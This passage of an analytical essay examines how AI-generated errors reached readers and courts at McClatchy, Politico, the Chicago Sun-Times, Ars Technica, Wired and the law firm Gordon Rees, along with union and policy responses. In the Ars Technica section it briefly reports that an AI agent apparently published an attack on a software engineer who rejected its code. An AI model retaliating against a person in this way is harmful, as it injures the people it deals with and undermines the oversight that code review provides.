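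A reviewer comparing this article with its source might have found no errors. A family planning a visit might have found it useful, although the original already had the same information. Its weakness was that it existed mainly to appear in search results, and a reviewer checking facts has no reason to object to that. A newspaper paying a reporter to write it would probably have asked whether it was worth doing.

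An older McClatchy tool did more harm. It gathers published articles into lists called curations, which editors usually review but the original writers seldom see before publication, according to the Seattle newspaper The Stranger. In June 2025 the Idaho Statesman published a curation that wrongly listed Clairvoyant, a Boise brewery, as closing. The brewery had announced in January that it would close and in February that it would stay open, and the Statesman had reported both announcements correctly. The brewery's co-owner said that sales had since been down 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month, and that people still called every week to ask whether it was open.

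An editor who compared the list with the January article would have found that they matched. The reporter who covered the brewery could have caught the mistake from memory but had no chance to under this process.

### Review as extra work

Several McClatchy journalists told Keierleber that the Content Scaling Agent had added to their workload because they had to check and correct its output. Others refused to use it and said that fixing its errors took up their time. Columbia Journalism Review likewise wrote of the Swalwell article that reporters now had to check machine-written copy against their own material for mistakes they would not have made themselves.

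If an editor orders five 800-word versions of an 1,100-word article, each for a different audience, someone has to compare 4,000 words with the original, about 3.6 times as much as the reporter wrote. The editor decides how much checking there is to do, but may not be the one who does it.

As in the model, the firm bears only part of the cost of this labor, so a tool can look efficient to executives even though it takes up reporters' time. The model also suggests paying for checking. WNIP mentions that AI use is part of McClatchy's performance reviews, but it doesn't mention any credit for finding errors. A reporter who spent an afternoon correcting AI versions would finish fewer stories of their own.

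Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the Bee's union, worried that editors would be overburdened if they had to run the tools while still editing reporters' work.

### Management's case

McClatchy could argue that, at least by its own rules, it did not publish unchecked AI output. It required review, and in the Swalwell case the people who knew the subject best reviewed the output. It said the tool took over the mechanical work of adapting stories so that journalists could spend more time on original reporting. Vetter said the tool was faster and more accurate than adapting stories by hand.

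McClatchy could also cite its readership. Nelson said some versions had done better than the originals, and in April the tool wrote four of the company's top five articles. The company said it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, which fits its claim that AI was supporting reporters.

The time savings are the weakest part of this argument. The tool saves time only if someone would otherwise have written the versions by hand, but its purpose was to publish more of them. Even if each version takes less time, reporters could spend more of their week on them. McClatchy has released no measurements that would show whether the tool saves time overall. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Idaho Statesman's union, said in April that staff could not get a real answer when they asked how the company knew its AI tools were working.

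The traffic is better evidence, since the company was trying to attract readers and some of the articles clearly did. But a version that gets more traffic than the original may be taking some of the original's readers, so the newspaper may gain less than it seems.

### Byline refusals and contracts

On March 27, 2026, 31 of the Bee union's 35 members told management that they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced. Their contract let reporters do this if they objected to how the paper used a story. Lange called the tool "a betrayal of the public's trust". On April 1 the paper's executive editor, Chris Fusco, agreed not to add reporters' names. By May journalists at many other McClatchy papers were withholding their bylines too.

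The articles continued despite the refusals, but management in many newsrooms put editors' names on them instead, with a notice about AI. This was arguably an improvement, since an editor can decide whether to publish an AI version and the original reporter often can't. But a March 31 story carried the credit "edited by Sacramento Bee staff", without any individual's name.

Unions also tried to make checking AI content a contract requirement. In January, *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reported on bargaining at the company's papers in Washington and Idaho. The union proposed publishing AI content only with human direction and editorial review. McClatchy crossed out that sentence and suggested limiting the requirement to content that AI had "substantially" created. The company also declined to set a policy for correcting errors in AI-created work.

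By April the two sides had tentatively agreed to require human involvement when AI content relies substantially on a reporter's work. Journalists at the five papers still held a one-day strike over pay and AI rules on May 26, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). In July they ratified a contract. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026) reports that it bars the company from replacing staff with AI and from disciplining members for a chatbot's mistakes. The ban on discipline addresses the problem in the Swalwell case, where the company blamed nobody but pointed out that reporters had approved the article.

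### Where the grievances stand

Unions at the Miami Herald, the Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances over the tool in April, formally claiming that McClatchy had broken their contracts. The unions at the Idaho Statesman and the four Washington papers also filed grievances. Many of the contracts require notice, usually 30 days, before the company introduces major new technology, and the unions said McClatchy had not given it.

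No ruling or settlement appears to be public as of early December 2026, whereas an arbitrator has decided a dispute over AI at Politico. Even a win for the McClatchy unions would mostly establish that the company should have told them sooner, because a notice clause does not regulate how many versions an editor may order or how much time a reporter gets to check them.

### The layoffs and Project Catalyst

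On September 10, 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized journalists and media workers at 17 publications. The NewsGuild put the share of unionized workers laid off at 40 percent (*McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers*, 2026), while the Associated Press put it at about 30 percent (Noveck, *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, 2026). The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The cuts were far larger than the 35 reporter positions management had cited in the spring.

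They also removed people who could have checked AI articles. The Centre Daily Times, one of the first papers to use the tool, lost three of its five news reporters. That left it with two news reporters, a sports reporter and two editors.

At another town hall on November 6, executives said that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17 percent in a year and unique visitors 39 percent. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) describes the plan they presented, Project Catalyst, which would put AI agents into daily work across the company and automate "non-core as well as core functions". Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would also "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". The company has launched four websites, on crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports, that feature AI-generated articles and sponsored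 content.

Debt adds to the pressure. Chief financial officer Joe Settineri said debt payments already take up much of the company's profit, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### What the tool may have caused

McClatchy was cutting its news operations months before the Content Scaling Agent reached most of its newsrooms. The media newsletter Status reported that the company closed its Washington bureau and its real-time news operation in November 2025. In a memo on the September layoffs, Farmer said the company had maintained its investment in local reporters for five years. But Tofel (2026), in *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud*, points out that flat spending over five years is a cut of a little over 20 percent after inflation.

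The $34 million fall in revenue also came too early to blame on the tool. Executives announced the fall when the tool had been in wide use for only a few months, and it was one of their reasons for wanting more articles.

The November figures are harder to interpret because the tool was in wide use for about eight of the twelve months they cover. WNIP argued from the earlier figures that AI articles were bringing in clicks without building loyalty. That is plausible, but subscribers may also have left because of price, or because their paper had less local news after years of cuts. The tool did not reverse the decline, but it may have slowed it, made it worse or had no effect.

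There is also no direct evidence that AI caused the layoffs. A person close to the company's executives told the New York Times that it had not, and Farmer blamed weak subscriber interest in a memo. McClatchy told the Idaho union that it was not laying people off because it couldn't pay wages, which is hard to reconcile with Dorsey's remark two months later about keeping the business afloat. Lange says the Bee's contract forbids AI from "directly" leading to layoffs, and that the word leaves the company a lot of room. A company can cut reporters because of falling revenue and then use AI to replace their work, and it would be difficult to prove that the plan to use AI came before the cuts.

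McClatchy is well placed to measure how the tool affected readership because its papers adopted it at different times. The Herald and the Centre Daily Times were early, the Bee and the Charlotte Observer followed in March, and the Statesman was still not using it in April. If the early papers lost subscribers faster than the others in those months, that would be some evidence that repackaged articles drive readers away. The figures made public so far cover only the chain as a whole.

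## Politico: AI products published without editors

Politico, a Washington news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, released two AI products in 2024 and 2025 whose text reached readers without an editor approving it. McClatchy, by contrast, required someone to read what its AI tool wrote. The PEN Guild, the union for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, took Politico to arbitration, in which a neutral person hears a dispute and issues a binding decision. The union won in November 2025.

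### Summaries that outran the editors

During the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, Politico put AI-written summaries of the event on its homepage. Editorial staff learned of the feature about an hour before it started, according to the journalist Brian Merchant, whose account appears in Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*. The tool misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother. Someone took the entry down, but Politico published no correction.

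Politico used the feature again that autumn for the vice-presidential debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz. The feature repeated Vance's words about "illegal immigrants", a term that Politico does not let its writers use. Vance had said it, so only an editor who knew the house rules would have changed it, not someone checking against the transcript. In the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), the union also complained that one summary used the barred phrase "criminal migrants" and misattributed political actions, and that Politico quietly removed the errors.

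Editors nominally controlled these summaries. But the tool, LETO, updated its copy so quickly that they could barely keep up, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*, a commentary on the arbitration hearing transcript. The arbitrator later found that the summaries had gone up without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. Editors who can't keep up with the tool can only remove mistakes after readers may have seen them.

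### Reports written to order

The other product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's expensive policy service. Politico developed it with Capitol AI. A subscriber typed in a topic and received a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's reporters.

Politico staff tested the AI tool and taped printouts of its results to a newsroom wall. One staff member asked it what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about. Neither group exists, but the tool answered that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and the plumbers supported a bill on taxing tips, as Tani (2025) reported in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. Another report from the tool referred to "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", which the Supreme Court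 had overturned in 2022. Politico had broken the news of that decision weeks before the court announced it.

Ariel Wittenberg, a health reporter who chairs the union, asked for a report on President Biden's oil policies. According to Techdirt, the result was a page and a half long, and every policy in it was Trump's. It cited real stories by union members, and Wittenberg worried that subscribers would think the reporters had confused the two presidents.

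The lobbying question had a false premise, and false premises also caused chatbot errors in the BBC test. The Biden report failed even though the question was sound and the tool apparently had relevant articles to draw on.

Politico's product team corrected some of the errors that staff reported, including the one about Roe. But nobody could have reviewed the reports before release without changing the product, because the tool wrote each one when a subscriber asked for it. Subscribers wanted an instant answer, and an editor's review would have delayed it.

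Errors were also hard for outsiders to find. The NRC journalist could go through published blog posts, but Report Builder's output was behind a paywall, and each subscriber saw only the reports they requested.

### What the contract required

Politico and the union had already agreed on rules for AI in their first contract. They reached it after 20 months of negotiations, and it took effect on February 1, 2024.

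 The Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), the PEN Guild's parent local, posted the signed text.

The contract lets Politico adopt new AI technology, but the company must give 60 days' notice before introducing any that will "materially and substantively impact bargaining unit job duties", meaning the work of the journalists the union represents. If the union asks, Politico must bargain over the effects during those 60 days. If the two sides don't agree, Politico may go ahead with its final proposal. To use the summaries at an August convention, it would have had to notify the union in June.

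Another sentence requires human oversight and compliance with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics when the company or its employees use AI to assist in newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information".

The contract also requires journalists to get a supervisor's approval before using new AI technology in their own work, but the company put an AI summarizing tool on its homepage with an hour's warning.

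### Management's defense

Union members told Reiber (2025), for *AI in Court*, that Politico at first described the convention summaries as "just transcripts" and said they could not affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe things. Politico also argued that tools built by its technology and business staff fell outside the journalists' contract.

Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, made a similar case at the hearing on July 11, 2025. He said that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom" and was not subject to newsroom standards, because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output (Nieman Lab, quoted in Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, Schatz said no, because the information in them did "not reflect reality".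 MediaPost also quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

The company also called Report Builder a beta test and compared it to a search engine for Politico's own reporting. It told Tani that subscribers had requested a customizable summary more than any other feature and were thrilled with the early results. The tool carried a warning that it was still in testing.

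The contract's wording partly supported this defense. The oversight rule applies to newsgathering, and a tool that summarizes finished articles arguably does not gather news. No reporter had to use either product, so Politico could say that job duties had not changed. But the rule lists the "organization" of information as an example of newsgathering, and it covers AI use by "POLITICO or its employees", with no exception for tools that engineers build.

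Under Schatz's argument, a company could also escape a rule requiring editorial oversight by not providing any, because a product without editorial review would fall outside the newsroom's standards.

### The ruling

The arbitrator ruled on November 26, 2025 that both of Politico's products violated the contract. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had failed to give the required notice, offer an opportunity to bargain, or provide human oversight.

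According to the findings in the union's summary, the live summaries appeared at the top of the homepage, and Politico did not correct them despite factual errors and missing context. The reports had headlines and cited journalists' bylined work, but contained "glaring errors" that newsroom standards would not have allowed. Readers had little reason to think that either product came from outside Politico's newsroom, which weakens the "outside the newsroom" defense.

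He wrote that "AI is the clear winner" if the goal is speed and accuracy is sacrificed, but that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that he called some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

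The union has an interest in presenting the ruling as broadly as possible. Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would follow through on it. They added that the media landscape was shifting and "we must adapt quickly", according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025).

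### The shutdown

The two sides then negotiated a remedy for several months. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive the live summaries, the union announced in the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The process took about 21 months from the union's first grievance in August 2024. Politico launched Report Builder seven months into the dispute, and subscribers apparently had access to it for more than a year. The union announced no payment to journalists or subscribers, and Politico's main penalty was losing the products.

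### Why the union could stop it

The union contract's AI article predated Politico's AI tools. The contract otherwise frees both sides from bargaining over new issues until it expires, so without that article Politico could have argued that it did not have to bargain over the tools. The union had also promised not to strike during the contract, which left arbitration as its main way to force a change.

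The union could also complain on behalf of all its members, without showing that a particular journalist had lost money. A subscriber who received a bad report would have had to notice the error, and could then only have complained about a product labeled as a test. The journalists were unusually good at finding errors because they knew the subject and had often written the articles that the tool drew on, and they had a reason to look because their reputations were at stake.

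Finally, an arbitrator, rather than management, judged the company's defense. Under the contract, the two sides can choose an arbitrator by taking turns striking names from a panel of five. They split the shared costs, and the arbitrator's decision is final. If the company had decided the dispute internally, Schatz's view that newsroom standards did not apply might well have settled it.

### Limits of the remedy

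Most American journalists have no union, as Techdirt points out, and the ruling binds only Politico and the PEN Guild. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but they will be interpreting contracts with different wording.

The ruling depended on notice as well as accuracy. If Politico had told the union in time and bargained in good faith, it could have implemented its final proposal over the union's objections. The union could then have relied only on the oversight rule, and would have had to argue that the products counted as newsgathering.

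"Human oversight" is also vague and, like human review, need not include any checking. The arbitrator did not need to decide how much oversight is enough, because he found that Politico had published the products without editing or editorial review.

The contract expires on January 31, 2027, and so does the right to take new disputes to arbitration under it. Until then, Politico cannot remove the oversight rule without the union's written agreement. After that, whether the rule survives depends on the next round of bargaining.

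### AI clauses at other newsrooms

More than two dozen NewsGuild contracts include language on AI, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. That article and Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describe what journalists have won and what employers have resisted.

| Newsroom | Clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The New Republic | AI may assist editorial work but may not be the primary tool for creating it | Won |
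| Ziff Davis | The company must label content that AI creates, curates or modifies | Won |
| New York Times technology staff | A committee discusses generative AI, meeting twice a year if the union asks | Won after an eight-day strike |
| New York Times newsroom | Any use of AI must have human oversight | Management struck out or altered this and most other AI proposals in April 2026 |
| EdSource, a California education site | The union must approve generative AI tools | Staff rallied for it in April 2026 |

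These clauses would have had different effects at Politico. The New Republic's rule would seem to forbid text that AI mostly wrote, but it refers to use by union-represented employees, so a company might again argue that it doesn't apply to tools its engineers built. Ziff Davis's rule avoids that problem because it applies to any AI content in a publication that carries union members' bylines, whoever built the tool. But it requires only a label, and a labeled report about the Basket Weavers Guild would still be false. The Times committee can discuss a product but can't stop it.

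The Times's editorial principles already prohibit using generative AI without human guidance and review, but in the newsroom dispute, managers resist putting the same rule in the contract because they want flexibility as the technology changes. Tyson Evans, chief product and brand officer at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, gave a similar reason after staff there held a one-day strike in April 2026. He argued against making commitments in a multiyear contract because it was "too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up."

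That objection is reasonable against a list of banned tools, which could be out of date within a year. It is weaker against a rule like Politico's, which names no tools and lets the company adopt new ones after 60 days. The employer mainly gives up the power to decide for itself whether it has followed its own policy.

Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents Associated Press journalists, compared bargaining over AI to "nailing Jell-O to the wall" because the technology changes after each agreement. He said in the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* that deciding which uses to allow is harder than protecting jobs. Journalists at papers without contracts have fewer options, as the differences over bylines at McClatchy showed. A director of the National Union of Journalists of the Philippines said that most newsrooms there have only general provisions on responsible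 AI use, and that the national union can only issue statements and recommend policies.

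## Chicago Sun-Times and Ars Technica: errors nobody was assigned to catch

Politico's managers knew that no editor would read Report Builder's reports before subscribers did. The Chicago Sun-Times and Ars Technica, a technology news site that Condé Nast owns, published invented material without knowing that AI had produced it. At both publications, the people who released the work trusted that someone else had checked it.

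### The summer supplement

"Heat Index" was a guide to summer, with advice on moonlight hikes, lemonade stands and hammocks. King Features sold it to a handful of newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer published it as a 56-page supplement on Thursday, May 15, 2025, and the Sun-Times distributed a 64-page version that Sunday.

The Sun-Times reading list recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although the writers they were credited to did (PEN America, 2025). The invented books included a climate novel by Isabel Allende and a thriller by Andy Weir about an AI system that secretly influences world events. According to CBS News, the last five books were real, but none was new, and one dated from 1954.

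Anyone who looked up the first title would therefore have found a fake, and checking three titles at random would have given a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. Spot checks of legal citations from newer AI models usually find nothing wrong, but even a quick one would have worked here.

Other articles in the supplement had errors that were harder to find. One quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found that a Mark Ellison does work in that area, but for a forest therapy company he founded. He told them he had never communicated with the writer. An editor who searched for the name would have found a real person with plausible expertise, and would have had to contact him to find out whether the quote was real.

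### What each link assumed

The writer was Marco Buscaglia, who edited and proofread for AT&T by day and freelanced late at night. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check them. He told Beres and Warzel that he had sometimes seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though he may have earned more for this job. At that rate, an extra half hour looking up names would sharply reduce a writer's hourly pay.

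Buscaglia sent King Features his first draft, and the company apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Its ban on AI-written content relied on writers to follow it or admit when they hadn't, and the company said he had done neither. King Features can't easily blame a deadline, because Buscaglia had assembled the package in February, about three months before it ran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

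The Sun-Times's circulation department, not its newsroom, chose the supplement and put it in the paper. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times, reviewed the supplement or earlier inserts from King Features. Victor Lim, the nonprofit's head of marketing, told 404 Media that "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" at the supplier (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*).

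Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, approved the arrangement soon after she took the job in September 2024. She later wrote that she had not looked into the inserts deeply and had reasoned, "Let's not sacrifice any revenue". Telander quotes the remark with some astonishment in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*.

Readers were the last to assume that someone else had checked the section. Both newspapers had put their logos on its cover, and the Sun-Times admitted it should have told readers the section came from outside its newsroom.

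In a chain like this, the writer, the syndicator and the newspaper each have less reason to check for errors if they believe the others will. Only one error in eight would reach readers if each independently caught half of them, but every error gets through if all three leave the checking to the others.

The Inquirer and the Sun-Times distributed the same false book list, although the Inquirer had an internal policy against producing content with AI and the Sun-Times had only a draft AI policy. The Inquirer's ban had no effect on the supplement because its newsroom had no part in editing it.

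### Whose job it was

The media commentator Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, does not really blame the editors at either newspaper, since the supplement came from a respected company. He thinks King Features should have edited it thoroughly before sending it out. This is sensible because one careful edit at the syndicator protects every newspaper that buys the supplement and takes much less work than a separate edit at each newspaper.

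However, the arrangement depends on the buyer knowing that the edit happens, and the Sun-Times only assumed it did. A newspaper could ask its supplier who checks names and titles, or look up a few itself.

Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes a broader explanation from the writer Dan Sinker, who said that the supplement's writer and editors, the business staff and even the readers did not care. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves out the newsroom's journalists, who cared a good deal. Miller (2025) reports in *Sun-Times in AI flap* that the Sun-Times union said the section had appeared without its members' knowledge.

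### The staff cuts

The Sun-Times had recently lost a large part of its staff. In March 2025, 23 newsroom employees, more than 20 percent of the staff, took buyouts that management expected to save $4.2 million, according to Poynter. South Side Weekly counted 30 departures, about 20 percent of the newspaper's staff, including most of the editorial board.

Telander, a sports columnist who took one of the buyouts, argues that the Sun-Times's own employees would once have produced a section like "Heat Index". But the newspaper had not been reviewing these inserts before the buyouts either, so the cuts did not remove anyone who would have caught the false titles.

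The cuts and the supplement are better understood as two results of the same shortage of money. A newspaper that can't afford to write a summer guide can buy one, which also saves the cost of the editing a staff-written guide would have received. Nobody has to decide to drop the second reader, because the bought pages bypass the newsroom.

### What the newspaper and the syndicator changed

A book blogger noticed the false titles and posted a photo of the list on the evening of Monday, May 19, four days after the Inquirer published it. When a colleague alerted Bell the next morning, she at first thought the photo was an AI-generated joke, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

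The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and did not charge subscribers for the premium edition, giving up some of the revenue the inserts were meant to protect. It also promised to label licensed material and hold it to the same standards as its own. A new standards team now works with newsroom editors to review such material, which nobody had reviewed before.

King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. It announced no change to its editing, and a spokeswoman declined to answer Ragan's written questions about its AI policy. The Inquirer said it was looking for ways to vet supplements better.

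### From a blog post to a false quotation

On February 13, 2026, Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, explained how this happened in a statement that Tobitt quotes. He had a draft and wanted to add material from a new post on Shambaugh's blog. He tried an experimental AI tool built on Claude Code to pull out relevant passages word for word. The tool refused to process the post, apparently because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.

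At some point in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his outline notes. He did not check the notes against the blog post before using them in the draft, and the paraphrase appeared in the article as a direct quotation. Edwards said he had been working while unwell.

The first tool was supposed to copy text, while ChatGPT is as likely to paraphrase it as to reproduce it. Someone at the Danish newspaper Politiken made a similar substitution in May 2025. The paper had a tool that wrote fact boxes from its own archive, but someone used an open AI tool instead and published errors about an author's books and prizes. Both failures began when someone replaced a limited tool with a general one, and the change was not visible in the output.

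Nobody else at Ars Technica caught the errors in the quotations before publication either, although checking them needed no expertise. The source was a blog post, and an editor could have searched it for each quotation in a minute or two. Shambaugh found the errors himself, as Futurism reported in *Drawing Lines*. He was certain to recognize them, so detection was about as likely as it can be.

Ars Technica took the article down two days after publication. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologized in an *Editor's Note* (2026) and said that a review of recent work had found no other problems, so this appeared to be an isolated incident. The site, which Condé Nast owns, then dismissed Edwards.

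### What the dismissal could fix

There is a reasonable case for the dismissal. Edwards covered AI for a living, so he knew that chatbots invent things. Other reporters at the site presumably quoted people accurately under similar conditions. Sources would also be reluctant to talk to a publication that tolerated false quotations.

But, as in the model of delegation, a penalty barely deters people who don't expect to make the mistake, and Edwards says he did not realize that the words in his notes were a paraphrase. A routine check of every quotation, including those the reporter has no reason to doubt, would help.

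Harsh penalties may also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. Peter Vandermeersch, whose blog posts NRC investigated, realized late in 2025 that two of them contained false quotations, but he did not disclose or correct the errors. His reasons are unknown.

The rewritten policy comes closer to the cause because it covers the step where the error occurred. The old rule barred Ars Technica from publishing AI-generated material unless it was clearly labeled as a demonstration. Edwards was using AI to organize his notes and did not intend to publish its output, so the rule gave him little reason to stop. Under the new rule, staff may not use AI tools to generate, extract or summarize material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

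The new rule still depends on the reporter following it. The passages Tobitt quotes do not assign an editor to compare quotations with their sources, so a reporter who breaks the rule by accident, or while ill, could produce the same result.

### Wired and the New York Times

Wired did have a second check but skipped it. On May 7, 2025, the magazine published an article about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. The article turned out to be an AI fabrication. Its supposed author, Margaux Blanchard, had responded promptly and pleasantly to the editor's notes, according to Wired's explanation in Talking Biz News.

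Wired admitted that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a "top edit", a second reading by a more senior editor. First-time contributors should generally get both. A fact-checker would ordinarily have tried to contact the couples, so the normal process would have had a good chance of exposing the article before it ran.

The fraud was discovered because the writer could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. Like the Mississippi Free Press's columnist, the writer had to provide more proof to get paid than to get published.

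The New York Times correction of May 2026 is closer to the Ars Technica case. The AI-generated quotation that the Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre misstated his proposal as well as his words. In it, he called on members of parliament who switch parties to resign and stand for election again at once. In the real speech, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove them. The Times had also attributed the quotation to a speech in March, while the quotation that replaced it came from a speech in April.

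The Times's note said that the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned, but it did not mention an editor. That is the usual division of work at a newspaper, where the editor questions the argument and structure but trusts the reporter's quotations. This made sense when a false quotation usually meant that the reporter had misheard or lied, but it works less well now that an honest reporter can unknowingly copy one from an AI tool.

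### Bans that take effect after publication

Many newsrooms forbid AI-written text, but often an outsider is the first to notice that someone has broken the rule.

| Publisher | Rule | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| King Features | No content created with AI | A book blogger |
| Ars Technica | No unlabeled AI-generated material | The man it misquoted |
| Crikey, Australia | No use of AI | An AI professor, on LinkedIn |
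| Harper's Bazaar, Netherlands | No use of AI to write articles | The author of a book it described |

Two of these people knew more than most readers because the article was about them or their work. An invented quotation attributed to a less attentive source might have stayed online for years.

Crikey had not sent its rules to the contributor who broke them. She said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrasing. Editor-in-chief Sophie Black accepted that the site needed to be clearer with new contributors and better at catching such cases before publication.

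A ban is hard to enforce in advance because an editor can't see how a writer produced a text, and detection software doesn't reliably reveal it. When Wired's editor grew suspicious of the Blanchard article and ran it through two detectors, both rated it as likely human writing.

Checking sources can catch errors regardless of who or what wrote the text. Looking up the book titles would have exposed the reading list even if Buscaglia had made them up himself. Crikey removed four articles over a breach of its AI rules, but Tobitt does not report that the breach had put anything false into them. A newsroom may still want a ban on AI to ensure that its writers do their own writing, but it should not count the ban as a check on accuracy.

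### Individual lapses and missing readers

Buscaglia blamed himself entirely. He told NPR, in *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), that the newspapers had trusted the content they bought and that he had betrayed that trust. He said elsewhere that he normally checks AI output. His employer's rule was clear, and looking up 15 books would have taken perhaps 15 minutes.

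The weakness in this account is that the problem went beyond one list. Several articles named people or gave credentials that did not check out, so he had missed errors repeatedly, and nobody else was responsible for catching them before printing. In her apology, Bell said that people had made choices "at every step in the process" and counted her own quick approval of the arrangement among the mistakes. The organizations' choices therefore explain the supplement's errors at least as much as the freelancer's do.

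Individual fault explains more of the error at Ars Technica. The site's rule was clear, the source was easy to consult, and its review found no pattern. But a single lapse by a sick reporter was enough for the site to publish invented quotes attributed to a real person, and dismissing him does not prevent another reporter from making the same mistake while working ill.

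## Law firms whose AI policies failed

Several large law firms already had AI rules in writing when their lawyers filed invented cases and quotations. Following those rules would have prevented the errors, whereas Ars Technica had to write a new rule to cover what its reporter did. American judges often make lawyers explain such filings in public, so outsiders can compare what a firm required with what its lawyers did.

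### Gordon Rees and the Jackson Hospital bankruptcy

Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani has more than 1,600 lawyers in over 80 offices, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K*. In 2025 Cassie Preston, a lawyer in its Atlanta office, represented Progressive Perfusion, which had provided services during open-heart surgery at Jackson Hospital. The hospital had filed for bankruptcy in Alabama and owed Progressive money. Preston argued that some of the hospital's Medicare income belonged to Progressive, which would have put her client ahead of other creditors.

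The US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. Judge Christopher Hawkins doubted Preston's sources before anyone mentioned AI. On July 8 he told her that the regulations she cited did not support her argument. She offered *In re Columbia Gas System*, a case about a company that transported and sold natural gas, and insisted that it was specific to Medicare.

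Hawkins denied her motions a week later, and on July 29 she asked him to reconsider. He and lawyers for the hospital and for its lender checked the citations in that request. Some of the cases did not exist, some quotations did not appear in the cases cited, and some real cases did not support the argument.

Preston's explanation changed several times. In papers filed less than ninety minutes before a hearing on August 26, she called the problems "clerical defects" and dismissed the suspicion of AI use as unsupported. The papers included one of the invented quotations again, this time attributed to a different case. At the hearing, Hawkins asked whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the motion. "No, sir," Preston answered. She said a younger lawyer had started it and she had finished it without checking the citations as she should have.

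Preston admitted in October that this was untrue (*Cassie Preston's Response to Order to Show Cause*, 2025). She wrote that she had not used AI herself but knew that someone else had, and that it was not an associate at the firm. She offered to name the source in private. Progressive's new lawyer raised concerns about attorney-client privilege, so the private hearing covered only Preston's personal circumstances, and the public record does not identify who used AI.

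Gordon Rees paid the full $55,721.20 in legal fees that the other side requested, with $35,227.20 going to the lender and $20,494 to the hospital. In November, Hawkins publicly reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission to appear in his court. He also ordered her to send his opinion to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in her pending cases. By then she had left the firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). Hawkins did not sanction the firm.

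### What the firm's policy could not do

Gordon Rees had adopted an AI policy in June 2023. Lawyers needed the IT department's approval to use an AI program, and had to verify the accuracy of its output before releasing it outside the firm. Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that the situation would not have arisen if Preston had followed the policy.

That is true, but the firm had no record that she had acknowledged it. On July 30, one day after she filed the faulty motion, the firm issued an updated policy with more emphasis on verification. Management did not yet know about the motion.

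Preston told Hawkins that she normally checked citations in Westlaw, the legal database, but had not done so this time, so a better explanation of the rules would have taught her little. The firm's bigger weakness was that it had no way to notice the problem. Hawkins had questioned her sources in open court on July 8 and July 15, and on August 21 her opponents accused her in writing of fabricating quotations. Hawkins encouraged her to speak to the firm's leaders during a recess on August 26, but she did not. Management found out only after he issued a formal order on August 28.

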